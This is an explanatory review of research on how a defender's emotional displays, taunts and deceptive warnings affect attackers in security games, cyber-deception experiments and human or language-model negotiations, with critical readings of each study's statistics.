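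The results from these ten people roughly show how much groups can differ by chance. Averaged over both sessions, so that mood cancels out, the two sets of about five people differed by 0.18. Chance differences shrink with the square root of group size, so groups of 20 might typically differ by half that, or 0.09. That is slightly more than the difference used to support the claim about discouragement.

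This is a crude estimate from very few people. Pepper's tone could well have had an effect of 0.08, but the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably, so the headline finding is best treated as a guess.

### The missing silent robot

Even if the gap is real, we can't tell whether discouragement made people play worse or encouragement made them play better, because nobody played against a silent or neutral Pepper.

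Both kinds of remark may have done harm. In the interviews, 12 of the 40 participants said they thought the robot was trying to distract them. Eight of them had heard discouraging remarks and four had heard encouraging ones. One of those four compared the experience to doing homework while a friend kept talking.

Overall, these players had a λ of 0.54, while the online workers in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments had a λ of 0.77. If talking itself caused that difference, it lowered λ about three times as much as the switch from encouraging to discouraging words did. But Roth and colleagues point out that their players were also in an unfamiliar room, facing a robot, and that no money depended on the result. The games may also have differed, and estimates of λ vary greatly with the payoffs.

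An experiment on basketball free throws included the control missing here. In *Effects of Opponent Verbal Antisocial Behaviour on Anger, Attention, and Performance*, Ring, Kavussanu and colleagues (2018) had 60 sports students compete against an opponent who was secretly working for the experimenters. As the students shot, the opponent insulted some of them ("A blind man would score better than you"), chatted to others ("Look at that squirrel") and watched the rest in silence. The insults made students angrier than the chat did, but both were about equally distracting. The three groups scored about equally well, although students who felt angrier tended to be more distracted and to shoot worse.

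If the same is true of gates, a robot that talked about squirrels might distract an attacker as much as one that insulted him.

### Insults from other robots and other people

An experiment that Spatola and colleagues published in 2018 seems to contradict Roth's conclusion. It used the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's letters while ignoring its meaning. According to *Can humanoid robots be used as a cognitive offloading tool?*, participants did the task alone, then again while a robot they had already met stood beside them. The word's meaning interfered less with their answers if the robot had been unpleasant to them earlier, but a robot that had been pleasant made no difference.

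The unpleasant robot was contemptuous and made negative comments about the participant's intelligence (World Economic Forum, 2018). The improvement was about as large as human supervisors had produced in earlier experiments. Being watched seems to help with this task in general, since *Meta-Analysis of Social Presence Effects on Stroop Task Performance* found that people deal with the interference somewhat better in company than alone (a standardised effect of 0.30). So perhaps people only feel watched by a robot if it has given them a reason to be wary of it. However, *The Presence of a Humanoid Robot Can Be Detrimental to Human Performance*, by Ghiglino, De Tommaso and colleagues, reports that a robot worsened performance on a task that tests attention.

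Spatola's result and Roth's could both be right. Spatola's robot was rude before the task and then quiet, so it could make people more alert without interrupting them, whereas Roth's robot, Pepper, insulted people while they were trying to compare eight gates. The tasks also require different abilities, because people doing the Stroop task have to ignore a distraction but don't have to weigh risks, as they do when choosing a gate.

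The studies of insults between people suggest that the type of task matters a lot. Yip, Schweitzer and Nurmohamed (2018), in *Trash-talking*, ran six experiments in which participants thought they were exchanging messages with an opponent, who was really working for the experimenters. Several of the experiments used a task that takes effort but very little thought. Participants had two minutes to drag as many sliders as possible to target positions on a screen, and the winner got a dollar.

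One of these experiments, with 369 people, had three controls. People who received insults completed 6.30 sliders on average, compared with 5.63 for those who received neutral messages, 5.39 for those who had no contact with the opponent, and 4.68 for those who had only chatted with the opponent beforehand. The insults therefore improved performance by 0.67 to 1.62 sliders, depending on the control, which shows how much a result can depend on the comparison that Roth and colleagues left out.

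The insults made people worse at a task that required insight. Yip and colleagues showed 205 people a picture of a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and asked how to fix the candle to a wall using only these. (The answer is to empty the box and tack it up as a shelf.) Fifty-two per cent of those sent neutral messages solved the problem, compared with 37 per cent of those sent insults. On a set of anagrams, insults made no difference to the number of correct answers, but they raised the share of people who cheated when marking their own work from 21 to 37 per cent.

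Discover's *Angering Your Opponent Is a Good Strategy—Sometimes* describes a similar split in other studies, where angry people did better on a test of strength and worse on a test of mental focus. People who could choose to anger their opponent did so more often before the mental test, so they seem to have had some idea of this difference.

The results for video games are mixed. McDermott and Lachlan found that insults made people perform worse in a racing game. According to UConn Today's *‘Trash Talk’ Really Can Put Players Off Their Game, UConn Researcher Finds* (2019), 200 adults played Mario Kart, and many of them felt ashamed first and then angry about it. But Ring and colleagues describe earlier work by Conmy and colleagues, in which trash talk during a computer game changed neither mood nor performance.

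Choosing a gate is more like the candle problem than the slider task, because trying harder only helps if the player uses the effort to work out what each gate is worth. So these studies give some support to the idea that insults would lower λ. They also suggest that insults could raise λ for a player who responds by checking his calculations.

An attacker could also choose a worse gate out of spite, and he would appear to be making a mistake because λ is based only on his own payoffs. Yip and colleagues told 142 people that they had won the slider contest and let them choose between two payouts. They could take 75 cents and leave their opponent 60, or take 60 cents and leave their opponent nothing. Nobody who had received neutral messages gave up 15 cents to leave their opponent with nothing, but 19 per cent of those who had received insults did.

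Insults from opponents and teammates also had opposite effects. In another of Yip and colleagues' experiments, people insulted by an opponent completed more sliders than those who got neutral messages (6.32 against 5.42), while people insulted by a teammate completed fewer (4.84 against 5.74). This makes it risky to apply results from helpful robots to a robot defender, which is an opponent. In *Is this all you can do?* (Rea, Schneider and Kanda, 2021), for example, 24 people doing squats exercised harder for an impolite robot trainer. In *Effects of gentle and rude vitality forms in social robots on humans*, 29 people juggling several tasks did better on two of them when the robot advising them moved gently.

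### A study that could settle it

No replication of Roth and colleagues' experiment seems to have appeared by December 2026. A good replication would need at least four versions of the defender: encouraging, discouraging, silent, and talkative about something irrelevant. If all the talking defenders reduced λ by the same amount, the cause would be distraction. If only the discouraging one reduced it, Roth and colleagues would be right.

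It would also need many more people. An effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected at the usual significance level. If the standard error with 20 people in each condition is about 0.09, as the data from returning players suggest, detecting a gap of 0.08 would take roughly 200 people in each condition. That is feasible online, where Nguyen and colleagues tested over 500 people, but the defender would then have to be a voice or a face on a screen. In a laboratory, it would be cheaper to have each person practise until they stop improving and then play against several versions of the defender in random order.

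The experimenter should pay players for their points and give the gates clearly different values, with the same gates and coverage in every condition. Some rounds should include a gate that is slightly worse for the attacker but much worse for the defender, to identify players who choose out of spite. The defender should express its own mood ("I'm furious today") and not comment on how well the player is doing. The analysis should treat each person, not each choice, as one observation. A simple way to do this is to estimate λ for every player, shuffle the condition labels among the players thousands of times, and count how often the shuffled labels produce a gap as large as the real one.

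## Whether attackers heed a defender's warnings

The players who faced Pepper could learn nothing about the gates from its remarks. A warning that a target is guarded can be informative, because the defender can make it depend on where the guard is. If even an informative warning has only a weak effect on attackers, an uninformative mood is unlikely to change their choices much by changing their beliefs.

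### A rule for false warnings

Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games*, added a second stage to the standard game. The attacker picks a target as before. He then either sees a warning that the target is guarded or sees no warning, and decides whether to attack or withdraw. If he withdraws, both sides get zero. The defender commits in advance to how often she will warn him at guarded and unguarded targets, and he knows her rule, so this is persuasion with commitment.

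In their example, 9 air marshals cover 20 identical flights, so each flight is guarded 45 per cent of the time. The attacker gains 1 on an unguarded flight and loses 1 on a guarded one, so an attack is worth 0.1 to him on average and he goes ahead. The defender loses 2 if the attacked flight is unguarded and gains 1 if it is guarded, an average loss of 0.65.

Now suppose the captain announces a marshal on all 9 guarded flights and also on 9 of the 11 unguarded ones. An attacker who hears the announcement has an even chance of meeting a marshal, so his average gain from attacking is zero and he may as well withdraw. If he withdraws whenever he hears it, he attacks only on the two flights in 20 with no announcement, and the defender's average loss falls to 0.2. The attacker's average gain is still 0.1, so the announcements help the defender without hurting him.

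The same reasoning gives the rate of false warnings for any target. With coverage x, reward R and penalty P as before, let f be the share of unguarded occasions on which the defender gives a false warning. She always warns when the guard is there. The attacker therefore sees a true warning with probability x and a false one with probability (1 − x)f. Attacking after a warning is worth zero when his possible gains and losses balance:

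(1 − x)fR = xP, so f = xP / ((1 − x)R)

One target in a later experiment had a reward of 8, a penalty of 5 and coverage of 0.51, so f is 2.55/3.92, or about 65 per cent. Out of 100 occasions, the attacker would see 51 true warnings, about 32 false ones and no warning on the other 17. If f were any higher, the attacker would gain on average by attacking after a warning.

The scheme works only if the attacker can rely on the defender to follow the rule. Without that commitment, the attacker would have no reason to believe the warnings, because, as Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) point out for cyberattacks, a defender whose claims of strength were believed would always claim to be strong. The scheme also requires the attacker to withdraw when attacking and withdrawing are worth the same to him.

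Xu and colleagues write that the signals have "no intrinsic meaning" beyond what the attacker infers from the rule, so a growl given under the same rule would work as well as a spoken warning. In a zero-sum game neither would help the defender, because an attack worth nothing to the attacker does her no harm. In other games she would rather lure the attacker than deter him, because she gains a lot by catching him and loses little if he succeeds. She could then commit to a rule that makes a friendly greeting the signal to attack.

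### The Insider Attack Game

Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, tested the rule on online workers. Each player took the role of an employee trying to steal data from one of six computers, while two security analysts monitored one computer each. The screen showed the reward, penalty and coverage for every computer. After choosing one, the player might see the message "This computer is being monitored!" and then had to attack or withdraw. The researchers told players that a warning could be false, but that no warning meant the computer was unmonitored.

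Everyone played 100 turns, in four rounds with different computers, and saw the result of each attack immediately. They earned a dollar plus two cents a point, with the bonus capped at $4.50. One group never saw warnings, another saw warnings under Xu's rule, and a third saw those warnings along with how often the warning at that computer was false.

| Group | Players | Attack rate predicted | Attack rate observed |
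|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 96 | 100% | 98.4% |
| Warnings | 98 | 33% | 79.4% |
| Warnings, with the rate of false ones | 96 | 33% | 81.1% |

Warnings reduced attacks by 19 percentage points, compared with the 67 that theory predicted. After a warning, the chance that an analyst was watching rose on average from a third to a half, yet players still attacked almost three quarters of the time. Almost half of the players attacked on more than 95 per cent of all turns.

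Players who knew the rate of false warnings attacked just as often as those who didn't, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain this result. Cranford and colleagues suspect that people either disregarded the rate or didn't know how to use it. The warning also hid the details of the chosen computer, so players had to remember its coverage and payoffs to take them into account.

However, the players' choices were less mistaken than the gap suggests. The prediction of 33 per cent assumes that an attacker withdraws when he has nothing to gain or lose by it. The designers set the value of attacking after a warning just below zero, so someone who ignored every warning gave up almost nothing, and total points did not differ between the groups. This is the problem of ties again, and the experiment shows that a defender can't count on people to break them in her favour. It doesn't show that people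 will ignore a warning when doing so would lose them a lot of points.

The warnings still helped the defender, who loses a point whenever a player attacks an unguarded computer. With warnings, players attacked about 80 per cent of the unguarded computers they had chosen, compared with nearly all without warnings. If they had always withdrawn after a warning, the figure would have been 50 per cent.

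### How memory keeps people attacking

Cranford and colleagues built a computer model of an attacker to explain why players so often chose to attack. It uses instance-based learning, a theory that people decide by recalling how similar situations turned out. For each turn, the model records whether there was a warning, what the attacker did and how many points he got. When a new warning appears, the model estimates the value of an attack by averaging past outcomes, and attacks if the estimate is above zero.

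Recent, frequent and similar experiences count for more in this average. In the simplest case, with no random noise and each experience stored once, the estimate is

V = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/√tᵢ

where vᵢ is the outcome of an experience and tᵢ is how many turns ago it happened. An experience from four turns ago therefore has half the weight of one from the last turn. For a decision after a warning, a memory of a turn without one gets only about a twelfth of the weight it would otherwise have.

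Suppose an attacker ignored a warning four turns ago and won 8 points, then ignored another on the last turn and lost 5. The older memory gets half the weight of the newer one, so his estimate for attacking again is (0.5 × 8 − 1 × 5)/1.5, or about −0.67, and he withdraws. But the model also stores what he expected before each decision. Before the loss he expected to win about 8, because the earlier win was his only experience of attacking after a warning. If that expectation counts as another memory from the last turn, the estimate becomes (4 − 5 + 8)/2.5 = 2.8, and he attacks again. Cranford and colleagues describe this as a form of confirmation bias, in which an early success reduces the effect of later losses.

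In *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models*, Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) report that the model attacked on about 79 per cent of turns with the stored expectations, much like the human players, and on about 49 per cent without them. Over 1,000 runs, it also reproduced the variation among people, from those who usually obeyed warnings to those who almost never did.

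The fit is less impressive because the researchers revised the model after seeing how people played. An earlier version had attacked too rarely. They also used the model to predict each player's next move, updating its memory as play went on. Its predictions were right between 86 and 91 per cent of the time, depending on the round. But people attacked on about 79 per cent of turns, so always predicting an attack would have been right about that often.

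The model also explains why people can draw opposite lessons from the same warnings. An attacker finds out whether a warning was true only if he attacks. If he withdraws, he gets zero points and no new information, so a few early losses can make him obey warnings for the rest of the game, even though half of them are false.

### Warnings that adapt to the attacker

A defender could try to get an attacker to believe its warnings again by sending only true ones for a while. Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020) tested this on 99 people in *Adaptive Cyber Deception*. For the first ten turns, all warnings were true. After every ten turns, they used a formula based on the memory model to estimate how likely the player was to ignore warnings and to choose whether the next ten turns should include false ones.

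Players attacked less often than under the fixed rule, but the defender did only slightly better. When she is truthful, she can't warn players away from an unguarded computer, and players who see no warning nearly always attack.

This experiment also shows that some people will ignore warnings even when they lose points by doing so. About 44 per cent of players attacked on at least 95 per cent of turns, and the program responded by giving them almost only true warnings. They lost points every time they ignored one. In a survey afterwards, almost 23 per cent of these players said that they ignored the warnings, and about 10 per cent said that they always attacked. None of the other players reported ignoring the warnings. Attacking every time still earned points overall, because two thirds of the computers were unguarded on average.

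The 2020 paper on personalised signalling went further and proposed tailoring the signal to each attacker. If the target is guarded, the program chooses whichever signal, warning or no warning, is more likely to make that person attack, so that he gets caught; if it is unguarded, the program chooses the one less likely to. The expected benefit was small, a 2.7 per cent drop in attacks, and the test used simulated attackers.

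### Fewer warnings

Giving fewer warnings worked better. *Warning Time* (Cooney, Vayanos and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the defender should sometimes stay silent even when the guard is there. *Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone* (Cooney, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea in the Insider Attack Game, first by cutting the number of warnings at every computer by a quarter while keeping the proportion of false ones the same.

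At the computer with a reward of 8 and a penalty of 5, this would cut warnings from about 83 to 62 in every 100 occasions, and 38 per cent of those warnings would still be false. The analyst would now be present on about 13 of the 38 occasions without a warning. A perfectly rational attacker would go ahead on all 38, so the defender would do worse against him than she would under Xu's rule. But she did significantly better than under Xu's rule against real people, because they obeyed the rarer warnings more often.

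Cooney and colleagues then trained two kinds of machine-learning model on 17,786 occasions when a player had seen a warning, and used them to choose how often to warn at each computer. Warning frequency was the most important variable in the simpler kind. The resulting schemes gave the most warnings at low-risk computers with small rewards, and roughly half the usual number at high-risk ones with large rewards. Compared with the uniform reduction, both schemes led to more attacks after warnings but left fewer unguarded computers without a warning, and they did better overall.

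When the program adjusted only the proportion of false warnings, it warned too often, players began ignoring the warnings, and the defender did significantly worse than under Xu's rule.

Cooney and colleagues also report that players became more obedient with experience. The change was slow and small under Xu's rule, which may be why Cranford and colleagues found only a slight, non-significant decline in attacks over the four rounds.

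Real warnings can also go unnoticed, and people can see warnings where there are none. Cranford, Ou and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for Uncertainty in Deceptive Signaling for Cybersecurity*, simulated this with 101 players by deleting 30 per cent of the scheduled warnings and adding one on 10 per cent of the turns that should have had none. They adjusted the rule so that attacking after a warning was still worth zero on average. Players kept attacking on turns without warnings, even though they now sometimes met an analyst on those turns, contrary to the instructions. They instead attacked less often after warnings.

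Cranford and colleagues suggest that players brooded on these unexpected losses and remembered them as if there had been a warning. Adding this "mulling" to the model made it fit the data, but they chose the settings for mulling to produce that fit. A simpler explanation is that this treatment was almost the same as Cooney's uniform reduction, which had the same effect. If 30 per cent of true warnings disappear and the rule keeps the proportion of false ones the same, the player sees about 70 per cent of the usual number of warnings at nearly every computer.

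### Exploiting hackers' biases and emotions

Most of these players were ordinary online workers with a few dollars at stake. More recent research has used people with hacking skills. The US intelligence research agency IARPA runs ReSCIND, a programme that aims to slow attackers down by exploiting their psychological weaknesses (*Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, 2025).

One of its projects, GAMBiT, ran experiments between July 2024 and March 2025. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that 61 people who had passed a cybersecurity test each spent two days breaking into a simulated company network of 38 virtual machines. For 41 of them, the network contained "triggers" meant to provoke particular biases. For example, a file named as if it held passwords exploited the tendency to choose whatever looks familiar, and fake administrator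 accounts tempted people to trust a label without checking it.

Attackers who faced triggers made less progress through the network (p = 0.0495) and sent a smaller share of their commands to machines on the real route to the data (p = 0.003). They also set off more security alerts. So cues designed with psychology in mind can probably slow skilled attackers, though the result for progress barely reached statistical significance and the researchers ran the groups months apart.

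It is less clear that biases were responsible. A fake password file would also waste some of an unbiased attacker's time, since he can't know it is fake until he looks at it. To isolate the effect of bias, an experimenter would need to compare these decoys with equally plausible ones that weren't designed to provoke a bias. Unlike moods, these triggers also give the attacker false information about the network.

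*A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (2025) lists emotional states among the weaknesses a defender could exploit, and notes that commercial deception tools do not track them. According to *Honeyquest* (2024), Ferguson-Walter found that deception affects attackers' emotions as well as their thinking, and that it works even when they know about or suspect it. *Honeyquest* also cites Gabrys and colleagues, who found that how often attackers scouted a network correlated strongly with their confusion, self-doubt, confidence, frustration and surprise.

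A correlation like this can't show whether frustrating an attacker would change his behavior, because a lack of progress may cause both his frustration and his extra scouting. These studies also concern the attacker's own emotion, provoked by decoys and dead ends, rather than his response to a defender who expresses frustration.

### What this suggests about mood

None of these experiments varied the defender's mood, so any lesson about mood is an inference. An attacker who learned as the memory model describes would remember outcomes with an angry defender separately from outcomes with a cheerful one. If her mood were unrelated to where the guard was, both sets of outcomes would have the same average in the long run. His estimates for the two moods would converge, and any meaning he first read into her anger should fade. A strong effect in the first few rounds could therefore be gone by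 the fiftieth.

Attackers can learn from experience only if they see results. Roth's players saw none until the end, so any effect of Pepper's remarks on their beliefs could have lasted through all 35 rounds. Someone who attacks only once can't learn from experience either. And if an attacker can withdraw, two early losses to an angry defender might put him off attacking whenever she is angry, and he would then never discover that the losses were bad luck.

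Learning would also do less to remove an effect that came from the attacker's feelings. An attacker can know that an insult reveals nothing about the guards and still be too annoyed to compare the gates properly. An experiment could separate this explanation from the one based on information by showing players their results after every round. If attackers use the defender's mood as information, its effect should shrink as they see more results, whereas an effect caused by annoyance might last as long as the insults do.

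## Emotional displays by computer opponents in games and negotiations

The phone sellers who conceded to an angry buyer believed that a person was angry with them. An attacker who knows he is facing a robot or chatbot may see no reason to care how it sounds. Since about 2010, researchers have tested whether emotional displays still change people's choices when people know that a program produces the displays and have points or money at stake.

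### Angry and happy programs

In *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents* (2011), de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch repeated van Kleef's phone-selling negotiation with one change. They told the 150 sellers, nearly all of them students, that the buyer was a computer agent. Points improved a seller's chance of winning $100 in a lottery, and sellers who reached no agreement got no points.

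After the seller's offers in rounds 1, 3 and 5, the program expressed anger, happiness or no emotion. Some sellers saw this as a typed sentence ("I am starting to get really angry"), others as an expression on an animated face. The table shows how many points sellers conceded between the first and last rounds.

| Program's display | Typed | Face | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 180 | 128 | 151 |
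| No emotion | 111 | 91 | 100 |
| Happiness | 44 | 55 | 48 |

Sellers conceded about 100 points more to an angry program than to a happy one. The gap was 88 points in van Kleef's first experiment, where sellers thought the buyer was a student, so the effect seems to persist when people know the buyer is a machine. Typed expressions of emotion had about the same effect as facial ones.

The evidence that anger or happiness alone had an effect is weaker. Only the difference between the angry and happy programs was statistically significant; neither differed significantly from the unemotional one (p ≈ 0.16 for both). The analysis also left out 24 sellers who settled before the last round. Each condition began with 24 to 27 people, but 25 remained in the neutral-face group and only 16 in the happy-face group. The displays may therefore have affected who stayed in the analysis as well as how much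 they conceded.

### Believing that a person is behind the face

Psychologists disagree about how people will react to a machine that expresses emotion. According to the "computers as social actors" theory of Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, people unthinkingly treat any machine that behaves socially much as they would treat a person. Jim Blascovich and colleagues argue that a virtual character has more influence the more people attribute a mind to it, so one controlled by a person should have more influence than one controlled by a program.

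Brain-imaging studies support Blascovich's view. A brain region involved in working out what others are thinking became active when people played rock-paper-scissors against a person, but not when they played against a program with fixed rules. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, like the simplest security games, so the result is especially relevant to an attacker.

de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale, in *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions*, tested the two theories in 2013 by changing only what people believed. They noted that their earlier work had left some doubt on this point, because the programs had human names such as "Ethan". This time, they told some participants that the face on the screen belonged to a "computer agent" and others that it represented another participant. A program was always in control.

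One experiment used the phone negotiation again, with 72 people in the analysis. The other used 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with 84 people. Each player got 6 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got nothing. The program defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous choice. A cooperative version of its face smiled when both sides had cooperated and looked regretful when it had exploited the participant, while a competitive version did the reverse.

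| Game | Displays compared | "Computer agent" | "Another participant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, points conceded | Angry / neutral | 167 / 157 | 287 / 102 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, share of rounds cooperating | Cooperative / competitive | 64% / 54% | 73% / 55% |

In both games, the display had a statistically significant effect only on people who thought they faced a person. De Melo and colleagues concluded that emotional displays have more influence when people believe the displays come from a human.

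That conclusion does not follow from the prisoner's dilemma results. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even though the two groups hardly differ, so the right test is whether the effects differ. In *People's Biased Decisions to Trust and Cooperate with Agents that Express Emotions*, de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch report that test for the same data, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.486). Across all participants, people cooperated in 69 per cent of rounds with the cooperative face and 55 per cent with the competitive one, a significant difference (p = 0.020). They also tended to rate the cooperative face as more trustworthy, at 5.5 against 4.8 on a seven-point scale, though this just missed significance.

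The negotiation result is stronger. Anger gained 185 points when participants thought their opponent was a person and 10 when they were told it was a program. Based on the published averages and spreads, the difference between those gains has a standard error of about 73 to 82 points, depending on the method, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the reported test statistic fits a group of only 12 people facing an angry opponent they believed was human, and their concessions varied widely. Van Kleef's sellers, who also thought they were dealing with a person, gave an angry buyer only 37 points more than an unemotional one. The 185-point gain is therefore probably too high, and so is the measured difference between people and programs.

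The two negotiation experiments gave compatible results when participants were told their opponent was a computer program. Anger gained 51 points in 2011 (standard error about 28) and 10 points in 2013 (standard error about 46). The precision-weighted average is about 40 points out of a possible 760, with a standard error of 24. That is close to van Kleef's 37, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

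A larger experiment gives better evidence that emotional displays matter when people are told their opponent is a program. In *Shaping Cooperation between Humans and Agents with Emotion Expressions and Framing*, de Melo, Khooshabeh and colleagues (2018) recruited 281 people online to play a prisoner's dilemma for tickets in a $30 lottery. Each person faced 18 opponents, described as either programs or people, with cooperative, neutral or competitive displays.

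The design also removed a weakness of the earlier study. In the 2013 study, the face showed emotion only after the participant had cooperated, and the analysis excluded the 42 people who had not seen both joy and regret. This tended to remove people who rarely cooperated, although de Melo and colleagues say that including them gave the same pattern. In the 2018 study, the software made each participant's first two moves so that everyone would see the important displays, and participants chose for themselves only in the third round.

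People cooperated most after cooperative displays and least after competitive ones. The displays explained about 6 per cent of the variation in cooperation that other factors did not explain. People also cooperated more with supposed humans than with programs, but only if the display was cooperative or neutral. After competitive displays, they cooperated equally little with both, so these displays reduced cooperation with supposed humans more than with programs.

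The same study also found that people cooperated less when the game's description emphasised exploitation than when it emphasised cooperation, although the payoffs were identical. This effect was about half as large as that of the emotional displays. So people in these games respond to more than the payoffs, even when the opponent has no feelings.

### What the smile is about

In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative and competitive faces both showed smiles and regret, and differed only in when they showed them. A smile after mutual cooperation suggests that the opponent wants to keep cooperating, while the same smile after the opponent betrays the player suggests that it wants to exploit the player again. People who only caught the opponent's good mood would have had little reason to distinguish between these smiles. The players' choices fit reverse appraisal much better, because they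 seem to have inferred what the opponent wanted from each expression.

*Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes later work that applied this to bargaining. In that work, people who could watch an AI's emotional reactions before negotiating inferred its hidden preferences from them and reached deals that were better for both sides.

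People can make such inferences only from an emotion that changes with events, unlike a general mood. The 2011 programs fell between the two because each reacted to the seller's offers but expressed the same emotion no matter how good the offer was.

### Catching a character's mood

A machine's display might also work by changing how people feel, as the view about the quality of an attacker's choices requires. *A Study of Emotional Contagion with Virtual Characters* (2012), by Tsai, Bowring and colleagues, examined this in three online studies. The colleagues included Milind Tambe, whose research group also did much of the work on security games.

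In the first study, 415 people looked at a still picture of one of four virtual characters, either smiling or neutral, and rated their own happiness from 0 to 8. Those who saw a smile rated themselves happier, by 0.8 to 1.9 points depending on the character. The paper reports a very low p-value for all four characters, but the averages and spreads it gives for the one with the smallest effect imply a p-value of about 0.07.

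The second study added a decision based on the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can hunt a hare alone if he doubts that the other will turn up. Participants read that they and an unfamiliar colleague, the character in the picture, each had to decorate some rooms in an office, and that working together would take less time. The 572 participants then rated how likely they were to help.

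| Character | Rise in happiness, picture only | Picture and decision | Picture and story, no decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 1.64 | 0.10 | 1.05 |
| Roy | 1.75 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Dia | 1.92 | 1.31 | 0.40 |
| Ellie | 0.78 | 0.45 | 1.19 |

People caught much less of the character's mood when they had a decision to make. Only Dia's smile made them significantly happier, and only her smile changed how willing they were to help. Happier participants were generally more willing, but each extra point of happiness went with only 0.15 points more willingness. Even the largest rise in happiness in the first study, 1.92 points, would correspond to less than 0.3 points on the eight-point willingness scale.

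Tsai and colleagues suspected that making a decision suppressed the contagion, so in their third study they told people they would be working with the character but didn't ask for a decision. The average rise in happiness grew from about 0.5 to 0.9 points, which fits this idea. But only Ellie's smile had a significant effect this time, and Dia's no longer did, so the results for single characters are unreliable.

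This is evidence against the idea that a defender's mood disturbs an attacker by spreading to him. The attacker is making a decision, which seems to weaken the contagion, and any feeling he does catch may have little influence on his choice. But the study is a limited guide to attackers because participants received a flat 25 cents, the story gave no payoffs, and neither choice was a mistake. It also tested only smiles, and a taunt can make someone angry without contagion.

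### Language models with emotions in their instructions

Anyone can now make a language model sound angry by telling it to. In most of the recent experiments covered here, both negotiators are language models, so the results describe how models react to emotion. They would be directly relevant if the attacker were an AI agent, but they can't show what a human attacker would do.

Keskin and colleagues used human participants, but they varied how well the machine read emotion rather than what it expressed. Sixty-six students in Türkiye each negotiated twice over a holiday with a small humanoid robot, which read their faces with a general model in one negotiation and with a model that adapted to each person in the other. With the adaptive model, the robot's own result was slightly better, by 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, and participants conceded more often. The participants' results did not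 change significantly. A defender who has committed to her coverage could not use this advantage, because she can't move the guard in response to the attacker's face.

Keskin and colleagues summarize earlier research in which a machine's smiles, virtual touch and warm manner made people more compliant, more likely to think the deal fair and more willing to negotiate again, even when the economic outcome was the same. Satisfaction can therefore change while choices stay the same, as it did for the people who enjoyed Pepper's encouragement.

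Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026), in *Deal Me Maybe*, ran the largest of the experiments on emotion between models. They gave a buyer and a seller one of five emotions or none, and had them haggle over 350 products, from groceries to houses. They repeated this with five language models, all old by 2026 standards. In half of the negotiations, the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so no legitimate deal was possible.

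The last column of the table multiplies the first two, which gives a rough average saving if a failed negotiation counts as zero.

| Buyer's emotion | Negotiations ending in a deal | Discount in those deals | Average saving overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| None | 15.3% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Sadness | 6.4% | 10.0% | 0.6% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
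| Anger | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fearful buyers got the best prices, but they made so few deals that happy buyers saved almost five times as much overall. Angry buyers almost never bought anything. This differs from the human results, in which anger helped, mostly because the instruction to be angry changed the angry model's own behaviour. The buyer decides whether to accept, and 87 per cent of negotiations with an angry buyer ended in a rejection. In van Kleef's and de Melo's experiments, the angry party followed a fixed script, so any effect had to come from the other side.

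The sellers' emotions are more informative, because the buyer has to react to them. Buyers with no assigned emotion reached a deal with 16.4 per cent of unemotional sellers, 7.6 per cent of angry ones and 27.2 per cent of surprised ones. Angry sellers gave smaller discounts, averaging 7.8 per cent across all buyers compared with 16.0 per cent for unemotional sellers, but their average markup was about a third lower after allowing for lost sales. The buyer may still have been reacting to firmer prices instead of the anger, since the angry seller was also instructed to resist requests for discounts. Results were similar when the instructions gave only the name of the emotion, but a model told to be angry may hold its prices more firmly anyway.

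Luca and colleagues also report that sellers cut their prices about twice as fast for angry buyers as for unemotional ones. The display of anger may have caused this, but negotiations with angry buyers were also shorter, averaging 6 rounds compared with almost 11. If sellers make their biggest cuts early, prices will fall faster on average in a short negotiation even if the seller ignores the anger.

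### Models trained to choose an emotion

Some developers have built negotiators that pick a new emotion each turn. In *EmoMAS*, Long, Liu and Xu (2026) combined three components: one based on game theory, one that learns from rewards, and one that checks whether an emotion makes psychological sense. A controller gives more weight to whichever has been most reliable. The game-theory component uses a table of payoffs for pairs of emotions, in which two joyful negotiators get 4 points each and two angry ones get 1 each. In the security game, by contrast, the defender's mood has no payoff of its own.

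The benefits were mostly small. In debt negotiations with GPT-4o-mini on both sides, the system scored 14.8 per cent and the plain model 14.5 per cent, with nearly identical confidence intervals. The largest gain was in persuading a student to go to bed, where the system scored 75.6 per cent and the plain model 57.3 per cent, but those intervals also overlapped.

In *EmoDistill*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect. They recorded 8,000 negotiations between models in each of four settings, then trained a small model to choose among 28 emotions and write messages expressing its choice. In debt negotiations, the small model averaged 72.2 per cent of the possible gain, counting failed negotiations as zero. A version trained and run without emotion labels averaged 38.4 per cent.

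Nearly all of that difference arose because one version reached agreement in 90 per cent of cases and the other in 50. The deals they did reach were about equally good (80.2 and 76.7 per cent). With only 20 test cases, the 34-point gap has a standard error of about 13 points if the runs are treated as independent, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

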